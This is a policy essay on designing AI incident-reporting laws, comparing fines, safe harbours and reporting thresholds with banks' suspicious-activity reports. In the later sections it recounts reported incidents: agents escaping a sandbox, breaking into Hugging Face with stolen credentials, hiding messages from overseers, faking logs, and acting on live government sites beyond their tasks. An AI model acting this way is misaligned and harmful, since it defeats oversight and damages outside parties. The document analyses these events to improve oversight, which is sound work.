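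The calculation slightly overstates the cost of filing, because the firm would suffer some of the legal harm anyway if the incident came to light another way. Allowing for this lowers the $1.3 million to $1.2 million, which is still above California's ceiling.

The events that go unreported would mostly be ambiguous ones. A developer that is certain it has had a reportable incident will file if the fine is above $204,000, well below the $1 million maximum. But if it expects reporting to cost it more than $498,000 in legal harm, even the maximum fine won't make it file, even if it is certain. An incident in which somebody died could easily create that much legal exposure, so the law may be weakest for the worst events unless something else forces the developer to report them.

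New York's RAISE Act has the same $1 million ceiling for a first violation and allows $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, far more than the $90 million fine at which the developer in the table would report even weak signals. The same company could therefore have too little incentive to report an ambiguous event to California but enough to report nearly everything to the EU.

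In all these cases, the penalty the developer expects matters most, and it may be far from the legal maximum. Takáts counts damage to reputation and the cost of enforcement orders as part of the sanction. For a frontier developer, angering the White House could easily be worse than paying $1 million. That gives it a strong reason to report incidents that others are likely to discover, but much less reason to report one that appears only in its own logs.

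OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in led to an EU investigation. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because the victim was another company. But a lawyer advising a developer about a purely internal failure could reasonably conclude from this case that reporting it would invite an investigation.

Developers could also file too many reports. Anthropic's automated search flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found only four break-ins. If a developer facing very large fines had software file a report on every flagged transcript, that one search would produce nearly twice as many reports as the SARs all American firms file in a year.

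### Fines and filing in the United States and the Netherlands

Takáts found that the American record fitted the theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterward. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks increasingly believed they could avoid scrutiny by filing more, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

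These trends are only suggestive, because prosecutors' priorities also changed after 2001, which could have reduced laundering cases regardless of how good the reports were. A comparison with a country that punishes banks lightly is more informative.

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the United States and the Netherlands, which both moved from fixed criteria towards letting firms judge what was suspicious, the United States in 1996 and the Netherlands in 2005. American deposit-takers filed 163,000 SARs in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, excluding money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007.

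American penalties were much larger than Dutch ones. American authorities fined AmSouth Bank $50 million and ABN AMRO $80 million. The Dutch maximum was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases of non-reporting for between €175 and €11,250. Yet Dutch courts convicted more people of money laundering relative to population, at about 12 a year per million inhabitants over 2002–2007 (the paper's figure is 15), compared with about 3 in American federal courts. The annual number of Dutch convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

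The comparison has several weaknesses. Money transfers made up 88 per cent of Dutch reports in 2007, and with them included, the Dutch total rose that year. The 2005 reform also raised a cash threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced filings regardless of the fines. Laundering had been a separate offence in the Dutch penal code only since 2001, so convictions were bound to rise from a low base. The Dutch FIU also screened reports against police and tax records before passing them on, so the convictions were only partly due to the quality of the banks' judgement.

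Unger and van Waarden attribute much of the difference to legal culture. Americans sue more, their courts award larger damages and their regulators punish more readily, so firms protect themselves with paperwork. The Netherlands had 84 lawyers per 100,000 inhabitants in 2005, compared with 373 in the United States. If that explanation is right, cutting one fine would change American banks' behaviour only a little. The explanation also suggests that American AI developers would worry a good deal about what they put in writing and, unlike banks, would file less as a result.

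Low fines did not permanently protect the Dutch from over-reporting, either, because a badly drawn rule can overwhelm an office with reports even when firms do not fear being fined. Dutch firms later had to report transactions simply because they involved countries on an EU blacklist, and they filed hundreds of thousands of such reports in one year. Fewer than 1 per cent of these contained potential evidence of crime, according to Couvée, in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations*.

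### What Italian banks did under pressure

A study of Italian banks offers a more careful test because it followed individual banks before and after an inspection. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used data from 2012 and 2013 on 736 banks, 325 of which supervisors inspected. They measured how each inspected bank's reports changed from the quarter before its first inspection to the quarter after, and compared this with the change at uninspected banks. The main version gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, business and past reporting.

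Inspected banks filed about 18 per cent more reports than they otherwise would have, or 3.6 more per quarter. The Italian FIU rates every report from 0 to 5, and the inspections added 1.7 reports per quarter rated 3 or higher and 1.6 rated lower. The share of highly rated reports did not change significantly, so crying wolf, which would have produced poor extra reports, does not fully explain the increase.

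Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. These inspections added about four more reports a quarter than ordinary inspections, whose effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Larger banks responded more.

After an inspection, banks filed 17 per cent more reports that they rated high-risk, but only 7 per cent more that they rated low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at spotting risk, or may have wanted to look as if they had. Since the FIU's ratings show no such shift, an office should not rely much on firms' own ratings of how serious their reports are.

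Supervisors did not choose banks at random, so the result depends on the study having accounted for whatever led them to inspect some banks and not others. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy and its FIU, the two bodies whose inspections they were assessing. Even so, this is the best evidence available on how pressure affects the quality of reports, and it is mildly encouraging. It is consistent with Takáts's model, in which raising the pressure from a low level also produces more good reports. Letters of reprimand are much milder than ABN AMRO's $80 million fine, and the study provides no evidence on the effect of fines that large.

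*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) is less encouraging. It covers Italy just before that, from 2009 to 2012, and concluded that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence after a reform gave them more discretion. The share of analysed reports that the FIU dismissed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2008 to 20.7 per cent in 2009, then fell to 4 per cent in 2011.

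The study's evidence that banks lowered their standards is weak. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues could not observe how much evidence a bank required, so they inferred it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes in each province. By that measure, banks appear to lower their standards whenever reports grow faster than crime, even if they have only become better at noticing launderers. The researchers say that their regressions show correlations, not causes. They attribute the later fall in dismissals to a new computer system at the FIU, so the dismissal rate partly reflected how well the office handled its workload. An AI clearinghouse could likewise wrongly blame developers for "useless" reports that its own staff had no time to read.

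The studies support the claim that heavy penalties can produce defensive filing, but not that every increase in pressure does. None of them identifies how large a fine must be before firms start to file too much. They also all concern firms that report on their customers, so the prediction that developers will stay silent about themselves rests on the model and on common sense.

### Changing the penalties

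Takáts's main advice was to lower the fines, which makes sense for banks that file on everything. Lowering them in California would be a mistake if the legal harm from reporting is around $100,000, because the maximum fine is already too low to make a developer report an ambiguous event.

A graduated fine would suit AI better. Takáts ruled this out by assuming that nobody can check what the bank knew at the time. But an AI developer has transcripts, internal messages and reviewers' notes, which often show what its staff thought. A law could allow a fine of $10 million if the developer's reviewers had judged an event likely to be reportable and the company didn't report it, but only $100,000 if they had seen a weak signal and reasonably decided not to report it. With the numbers in the table, the developer would report strong signals and leave out weak ones.

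Such a fine would also tempt developers to avoid writing down their judgements. The law would therefore have to require them to review alerts and briefly record each decision, and set a separate penalty for missing records.

Raising the chance of discovery has the same effect as raising the fine. With a $1 million fine and $102,000 in filing costs, the developer in our example reports on a strong signal once the chance of discovery reaches about 66 per cent. Inspections and protection for employees who speak up could both raise that chance. Judging by the Italian evidence, an inspector who can at least send a formal reprimand will probably achieve more than one who only visits.

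Takáts's other main proposal was to charge banks for each report. A bank that faces a $5 million fine and a 50 per cent chance of discovery files even on a weak signal, because the report costs $2,000 and saves it about $5,660 in expected fines. With a fee of $3,700 per report, the bank would no longer gain by reporting a weak signal, but it would still report a strong one, because doing so saves it about $388,000. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee discourages useless reports without taxing banks overall.

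For AI developers the fee would be harmful. It would add to a cost that may already be too high, and it would fall hardest on near misses and other uncertain events that a clearinghouse most needs to hear about. (A levy that pays for the office is a different matter, as long as it doesn't rise with the number of reports.)

Penalties for useless bulk filing have a similar drawback, because an official would have to decide which reports were useless, and developers afraid of that decision would leave out doubtful cases. There are so few developers that the office can call any that files too much. But it does need protection against developers that deliberately bury serious incidents. Unger and van Waarden suggest that a bank might flood the government with reports to hide its customers, and a developer could hide one damaging incident among 300 trivial ones. A narrow legal rule would deal with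 this by requiring developers to mark the reports they consider most serious, and by treating a serious incident as unreported if the developer knowingly leaves it unmarked.

### FinCEN's reforms of 2025 and 2026

The United States has tried to reduce defensive filing without cutting the maximum fines. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, which explains what banks do not have to do. FinCEN said it wanted firms to stop spending resources on work that does not produce information investigators need.

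Under the guidance, a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. The bank must have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rule. The invented cleaning business would still require a SAR because its deposits far exceeded its usual takings, but a shop that regularly banks $9,500 from its weekend sales would not.

Banks also don't have to write down why they decided not to file. If they had to justify not filing, but not filing a report, they would have another reason to file. If the memo cost $500, filing a $2,000 report would cost only $1,500 more than not filing, and the fine at which our bank starts filing on everything would fall from $1.77 million to $1.33 million. But AI developers have fewer decisions to record, and a missing report is probably a bigger danger than an unnecessary one, so a short note on each serious event they decide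 not to report is worth its cost.

The guidance also says that banks need not separately review a customer after filing a SAR. In October 2000 FinCEN had suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Many banks came to treat this as a duty to review every such customer again, and FinCEN took 25 years to correct the misunderstanding. A clearinghouse that publishes informal advice should therefore say clearly what is optional, and repeat it later.

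None of this changed the law. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a larger reform that would affect the penalties themselves. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious failures in running the programme. Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking some of these actions. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, focused on "significant or systemic" failures. FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

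In Takáts's terms, the proposal lowers the fine a bank expects for an isolated missed report but keeps the threat of punishment for one that ignores its duties. That seems a sensible way to reduce defensive filing, but nobody yet knows whether it will work. FinCEN's latest annual figures end in September 2025, before either the guidance or the proposal came out.

Governments also face pressure to enforce strictly. Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that in December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other bodies concluded that the United States was falling short in fighting money laundering. A government that relaxes enforcement to get better reports may struggle to explain this to critics who see only the weaker enforcement.

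### Protecting firms that report

A safe harbour protects a firm from some of the legal consequences of what it reports. American banks already have one, which stops customers from suing a bank for reporting them. A developer needs a safe harbour for reports about itself, and that protection is much more controversial.

Takáts also proposed a "safe harbor", but for a different purpose. Supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period, so that the banks would feel less need to file on everything. This protects a firm that misses a report. Giving AI developers the same protection would lower the penalty they expect for not reporting, when the aim is to reduce what deters them from reporting.

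The 12-month limit on regulatory liability that the Super Intelligence Force urged in November 2026 was closer to what developers need, although Emergent's account of it remains unconfirmed. If the account is right, the value of the protection depends on how much of a developer's expected legal harm comes from federal regulators. In our example, with a $1 million fine, the developer reports on a strong signal only if its expected legal harm falls from $100,000 to about $75,600. Protection from federal regulators achieves that if they account for at least a quarter of the harm. If they account for less, and the rest comes from private lawsuits or state attorneys general, the developer still keeps quiet, because advice to federal agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states. And if the 12 months only postpone enforcement, a cautious lawyer will treat the protection as worth very little.

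Confidentiality also reduces the legal harm. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a rival cannot use that law to get one from the state. But the exemption does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy during a lawsuit. A stronger rule, much like the one that already covers SARs, would keep the report out of civil cases but leave the underlying logs, emails and witnesses available.

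Complete secrecy would work badly for AI incident reports. A bank must not warn the customer it reports, because the customer might be a criminal. The people affected by an AI incident are usually victims, like the Philadelphia police, and they need to know. Other developers also need to know about the fault, though not necessarily whose it was. So the protection should cover the developer's account of its own mistakes, but the office should be free to warn others, and the developer should still have to notify those it harmed.

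The obvious objection to these protections is that they shield negligence. A developer could run a dangerous test with poor safeguards, report promptly when it goes wrong and escape the consequences. That would also weaken its reason to be careful. Suppose an incident costs the developer $5 million in liability if it comes to light, and 40 per cent of incidents do. The developer then faces an expected liability of $2 million per incident, which gives it a reason to prevent each one. Full immunity for anyone who reports would remove that liability.

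Protecting only the report removes much less liability than granting immunity for the incident. The victim can still sue, and a regulator can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. The protection can also exclude deliberate violations, false or incomplete reports, and repeats of a failure the developer had already promised to fix. The developer still gains some advantage, because a plaintiff who cannot use the report may never work out which logs to ask for. But without protection, the developer might not have filed a report, and the plaintiff might never have learned of the incident.

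Whether a safe harbour is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how many incidents would come to light without the developer's help. The more that would, the more accountability a safe harbour gives up and the fewer new reports it gains. The Philadelphia case suggests that few would, at least for minor incidents, because the police did not recognise that the tip was false until Anthropic told them.

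## Deciding which AI events must be reported

Fines and safe harbours affect only events that the law requires developers to report, and there may not have been any such events so far. In August 2026, California officials said that even the year's best-known AI incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, fell below the state's reporting threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could test how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to gain wider access and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until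 they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

The agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

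At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, as the research organisation GovAI notes in a September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The AI Office then asked OpenAI for more information about security, external evaluation and how the company monitors the use of its models, and asked Anthropic about the break-ins by Claude. Euronews described the companies' earlier disclosures as voluntary, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If so, OpenAI may have told the AI Office about the hack without accepting that it was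 required to.

OpenAI later filed a separate EU incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to message each other. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing and said such reports were "not just a tick-box", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### What the laws count as an incident

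The three American state laws use the same list of four reportable events. The table compares that list with the EU's definition and the voluntary federal ones, and shows how each applies to the Hugging Face break-in and to the visa applications that Claude submitted on the State Department's live site.

| Where it applies | Event | Condition | Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
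| California, New York, Illinois | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | "results in death or bodily injury" | No | No |
| California, New York, Illinois | Loss of control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | No | No |
| California, New York, Illinois | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | No |
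| California, New York, Illinois | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable | No |
| European Union | "Serious incident" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Disputed | Probably not |
| US federal guidance | Control incident | "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the operator's limits | Yes | Probably |
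| US federal guidance | Near miss | "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident | No, it went further | Only if not "significant" |

The four state categories come from *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats them almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May draft that would send reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The enacted Illinois law closely follows the other two states' definitions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

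The break-in did not meet most of California's reporting tests because nobody was hurt. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But no account of the attack suggests damage anywhere near the law's $1 billion threshold.

Whether the deception category applies is less clear. The law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not expressly cover it, although KQED says it does. Agents that fake their logs are plausibly deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring, but the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents escaped, hid their tracks and attacked a company, or that it did not, because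 agents looking for test answers are far from killing 50 people. Mission Local's account of the officials' statements does not make clear which condition they relied on.

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws would have required reports of more events. Late amendments to SB 53 added the requirement that a loss of control or theft of weights cause death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Without that requirement, California would have received a report on the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control. An earlier New York State Senate version of New York's bill covered a model acting "other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. That would probably have included the break-in, although OpenAI could have disputed the evidence.

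In New York and under the Illinois amendment, the duty to report begins once a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, notes that the EU's voluntary code likewise covers harm that a model "is reasonably suspected to have caused". These standards require about as little proof as the "reason to suspect" standard for SARs, but the suspected event must be extremely serious. An American developer reports on modest evidence, as a bank does, but the evidence must point to a death or a potential catastrophe rather than a $5,000 problem.

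The EU definition (DLA Piper, 2025) has no $1 billion floor, but it is unclear whether "serious harm to property" includes a breach of a company's servers. The code doesn't resolve this because, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, it leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. OpenAI nevertheless notified Brussels of both events. The much larger EU fines could explain this, but political attention could explain it equally well.

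The visa applications meet none of the state tests, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic. The case for reporting them is much stronger under the federal guidance. A control incident can consist of "unauthorized communications or interactions with external parties", according to a footnote by NIST, NSA and CISA, so it need not involve hacking. The only real doubt is whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant", which the guidance does not define.

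### Rules and judgements

A death is a matter of fact, but deciding whether an action was significant or a risk materially greater takes judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first. A government that relies on such judgements has less control over how many reports it receives, as the American figures for banks show.

FinCEN estimated that doubling the $10,000 threshold for currency reports and the $5,000 threshold for SARs would have reduced currency reports by 65 per cent in 2018 but SARs by only 21 per cent, according to GAO. Most currency reports must therefore have concerned sums between $10,000 and $20,000. Most SARs would have remained because they concerned sums above the doubled threshold and banks would still have found the transactions suspicious.

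The comparison is imperfect because the result depends on the size of the transactions that banks suspect. But it shows that a numerical threshold controls the number of reports mainly when crossing it triggers a report. The wording of the duty and the fear of a fine matter more when someone has to judge whether to report.

If California cut its thresholds to 25 people and $500 million, it would therefore probably receive no extra reports on the incidents of 2026. Removing the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control category would have a much larger effect.

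A factual trigger for AI might be that an agent gained access to an outside system without the system owner's permission. Staff can usually check this in logs, and two developers with the same logs should reach the same answer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI proposed a similar trigger for SB 53 in August 2026, covering "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI's version would cover the Hugging Face incident but not the visa applications, because anyone could use the visa form. It might also leave out a hijacked public wiki, which may hold nothing confidential.

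Reporting rules that rely on developers' judgement can make their report counts misleading. Suppose that two developers each have 100 cases in a year in which an agent contacts an outside system without being instructed to. If the law covers every such contact, each developer files 100 reports. Now suppose that the law requires reports only for cases with a "significant risk" of serious harm. One developer treats a 5 per cent chance as significant and files 30 reports. The other sets the threshold at 25 per cent and files four. The office might conclude that the first developer's models are more dangerous, even though the counts differ only because the companies' lawyers interpreted "significant" differently.

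Factual triggers, however, produce too many reports if the fact is common. A duty to report every sign of internet access would have required millions of reports from Anthropic's search for break-ins. Factual triggers are also easier to avoid. If developers must report only breaches of their own instructions, they can avoid reporting by giving their agents very loose instructions. For example, the instructions for the model that sent the false murder tip did not rule out submitting forms. Tying the trigger to the outside owner's permission removes most of that loophole.

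The third weakness is that a legislature can list only failures it has thought of. A sensible law would combine a short list of factual triggers with a general duty to report anything comparably serious. Banks already have a fixed rule for reporting cash transactions and a duty to report other transactions that seem suspicious.

### Whether to require near misses

GovAI's brief argues that mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents breached and the developers' own disclosures. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but those laws did not reveal these incidents.

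Some of the disagreement is about what "near miss" means. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines it as an event that could have caused real-world harm but didn't. If a model escapes its sandbox and harms nobody, the escape is a near miss under that definition, but it is already a control incident under the federal guidance. People who oppose reporting near misses may therefore be thinking of different events from those who support it. The case for reporting an escape is much stronger than for reporting a blocked attempt.

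The Hugging Face incident is the best argument for reporting less serious events. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, and the takeover of the German wiki happened that same spring. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in June and July. A report in May would have given the authorities weeks of warning that OpenAI's agents were finding ways to communicate outside their test environment, although nobody can say whether an official would have understood its importance.

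The rules should cover training and evaluation for the same reason. The break-in happened in a test before release, and one of the models involved was unreleased, but SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor effects "post-deployment". A reporting duty that starts at release would not cover the period in which developers deliberately remove safeguards to see what a model can do.

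Opponents have three good arguments. First, the volume could be enormous. If one in 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched contained a near miss, that search alone would produce about 48,000 reports. Second, the definition is vague, because almost any failed attempt to cross a limit presents some "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a successful one. Third, a detailed report can reveal secrets. An account of how a model nearly escaped might describe an unpatched flaw in the developer's network or the abilities of an unreleased model, and anyone who stole the office's files would have such accounts from every major developer.

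Developers could instead share near misses among themselves. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting "actionable information" to the right people. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but details of how they use it are unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Sharing could help developers fix a shared flaw quickly, but it would do little for non-members, such as the owner of a government website.

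These objections are convincing against a full report on every near miss, but much weaker against a periodic count. A count doesn't reveal how a flaw works, and it takes little work if the developer already keeps records, as the European Commission expects. The Commission wants providers to track signs of a coming incident continuously because they are often scattered and easily overwritten, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal.

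### Reports from outside the frontier developers

All three state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this definition misses much of the danger from agents. They would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, where people deploy it and what tools it can use. For example, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

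Matias and Zhang also point out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what the model does. They therefore want reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy AI. The same problem can arise with closed models. Fischer and Presta recount that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by an outside lab. The lab was at least as well placed as Google to notice the break-ins.

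Reporting duties should extend beyond the frontier developers, but a general duty on everyone who deploys an agent would be a mistake. FinCEN receives reports from some 335,000 filers, and an AI office with a similar number would have many of the same problems. It would be better to require whoever was running an agent to report the most serious events, whatever the size of the model, and to leave other reports from outside the frontier developers voluntary. The offices in California and New York must review what developers send but may choose whether to review reports from the public, which keeps the extra volume manageable.

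Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, can give models an incentive to mislead the people who test them and investigate incidents. This applies to frontier developers too, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. A developer that relies on an agent's own record to decide whether an incident is reportable may therefore make an honest mistake, so its report should state which evidence came from systems the agent could not alter.

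### A scheme with three tiers

A law can avoid choosing between everything and almost nothing by asking for less detail about less serious events.

Severe events require notice within 24 hours of discovery. These are deaths and serious injuries, the theft or escape of model weights, an agent that the developer cannot stop, and access to an outside system without its owner's permission. The notice can be a few lines long, because it only needs to let somebody limit the damage. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation before sharing preliminary findings.

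Control incidents require a short report within 15 days. It should contain the four items SB 53 already requires, plus the date of discovery, the limit that failed, how the developer noticed, and whether the model was in training, testing, internal use or public use. One report can cover a series of similar events.

Developers report near misses every three months as a count, with a sample of brief descriptions. Large developers already send California internal-use summaries on the same default schedule, so they could add the count to that routine. Each developer should also report how much agent activity it reviewed, since a company that looks harder will find more near misses.

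Six events, the last two of them invented, show where the lines fall.

| Event | What the developer files | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Immediate notice | They entered an outside system without permission |
| OpenAI's agents take over a dormant wiki to exchange messages | Immediate notice if they bypassed access controls; otherwise a short report | Some wikis let anyone edit their pages |
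| Claude submits 20 visa applications on a live government site | One short report | The form was public, but the task covered only a practice copy |
| A researcher asks an early Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message; it does so, then finds a way to reach the wider internet | Short report on the internet access | The researcher had asked only for the escape and the message |
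| Instructions hidden in a web page cause an agent to email a user's files to a stranger | Short report | A private person suffered harm |
| An agent tries to contact a forbidden website and the network blocks it | Quarterly count | The control worked |

The visa applications show why a short report on a minor event can be worthwhile. If Anthropic had noticed the first application, in May, and reported it within 15 days, the State Department would have had about two months to protect its form before the rest arrived in August.

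The hidden instructions would not count as a control incident under the federal guidance, which excludes actions that an attacker directed. That exclusion makes sense for engineers studying why agents misbehave, but it is awkward in a reporting law because a developer may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved. The duty to report should depend on what the agent did, so that the developer can report the event before finishing its investigation and add the cause later.

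The office should choose most of the sample of near misses itself. The developer numbers its near misses, and the office picks 30 at random. If the developer had 600 near misses and 30 of them (5 per cent) came from the same fault, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is about 79 per cent. If only six came from that fault, the chance falls to about 27 per cent. Because a random sample is likely to miss rare faults, the developer should also add the ten cases it considers most serious.

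### How a badly drawn line shows up in the data

The clearest warning sign is an office that receives no reports. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that developers are breaking the law, that they had no serious incidents or that the definition excludes the incidents they had. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but readers could not tell from a count of zero which explanation was correct.

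The office can narrow down the possible reasons for an absence of reports by comparing its files with events that became public in other ways. Suppose a new rule covers every unauthorised entry into an outside system, and past events suggest about six a year. If incidents occur independently, the chance of a year with none is e^−6, or about 0.25 per cent, so a year without reports would strongly suggest that developers are not reporting. With two expected incidents a year, the chance is about 14 per cent, and a year without reports would be only weak evidence of that. California's present rule covers such extreme events that the expected number may be well below one a year, so even several years without a report would not show whether the rule works.

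A second warning sign is a large number of reports in one vague category. Suppose an office receives 240 short reports and developers file 190 of them under "other significant risk". Either the specific categories leave out a common kind of failure, or developers find the vague one safer because it lets them admit less. The office should read a sample of the 190 and create a factual category for the most common pattern.

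Reports can also cluster just below a threshold, as the depositor's $9,500 payments did below the $10,000 rule. Suppose two developers have similar amounts of agent activity, but one reports 40 control incidents and 400 near misses, while the other reports two control incidents and 410 near misses. The second developer may have better controls, or it may be classifying control incidents as near misses. If three of 30 randomly sampled near misses from the second developer turn out to be control incidents, the same proportion of all 410 would be 41, enough to erase the difference between the two companies. With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 9 to 109, so the office should ask for more cases before it accuses anyone of hiding incidents.

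## Choosing what the clearinghouse does and where it sits in government

An office that receives reports under the three-tier scheme could store them for other agencies to search, it could read them and forward the important ones, or it could investigate the incidents itself. These jobs need different staff and legal powers, so a government should decide what the office will do before choosing which department to put it in.

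### Stores, filters and investigators

FinCEN mainly stores SARs, although its analysts also study some of them. The SAR on the invented cleaning business sat in FinCEN's database until a tax investigator found it in a search.

The Dutch FIU filters reports before investigators see them. A Dutch bank would report the cleaning business's deposits as "unusual", either because they met a fixed criterion, such as a cash amount, or because the bank had its own reasons for suspicion. The report would go into a database that the police cannot search. The FIU compares the names in that database with police records, and its analysts can ask the bank or a foreign FIU for more details. If the results point to crime, the head of the FIU declares the transaction "suspicious". The police and other investigators receive it only after that declaration. The tax investigator who searched eight months later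 would have found the deposits only if the FIU had already declared them suspicious, but could have asked the FIU, through a prosecutor, to look.

The Dutch FIU reports that it declared about 40,500 of 361,000 unusual transactions suspicious in 2017 (11 per cent) and about 92,000 of 1.9 million in 2022 (5 per cent).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes. It collects wreckage and recordings, interviews crews and publishes a probable cause, but it cannot fine an airline.

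Suppose an AI office receives 400 reports a year. Indexing them for a store takes 15 minutes each, or 100 hours. Reading each one, comparing it with earlier reports and deciding who needs to know takes three hours, or 1,200 hours for all 400, which is less than one person's working year. Investigating just ten at 400 hours each takes 4,000 hours. With so few reports, the office can choose to do more than store them. FinCEN has little choice but to be mainly a store, because it would need about 9,000 analysts to spend three hours on each of a year's 4.8 million SARs.

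A clearinghouse that stores reports for other agencies to search is of no use if they don't search it. According to GAO figures cited in Taggart's *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files*, only 4 to 8 per cent of American state and local police departments asked to search FinCEN's data in 2018, although almost 90 per cent of the large departments had staff who investigated financial crime. Agencies would probably search AI incident reports even less, because most would not know what to search for.

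An office that screens reports can fall behind. If it can read eight reports a week but receives ten, it will have 104 unread reports after a year, and a new one will wait 13 weeks. Dutch reports grew about fivefold between 2017 and 2022, while declarations little more than doubled. This doesn't prove that the FIU missed crimes, because fixed reporting criteria may have added many poor reports. But the police cannot search the reports the FIU holds back, so they are unlikely to notice its mistakes.

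A developer might hesitate to tell an investigative agency anything because the agency can demand logs and question engineers. The NTSB has less trouble with this because an airline cannot hide a crash, whereas many AI incidents leave a clear record only in the developer's logs.

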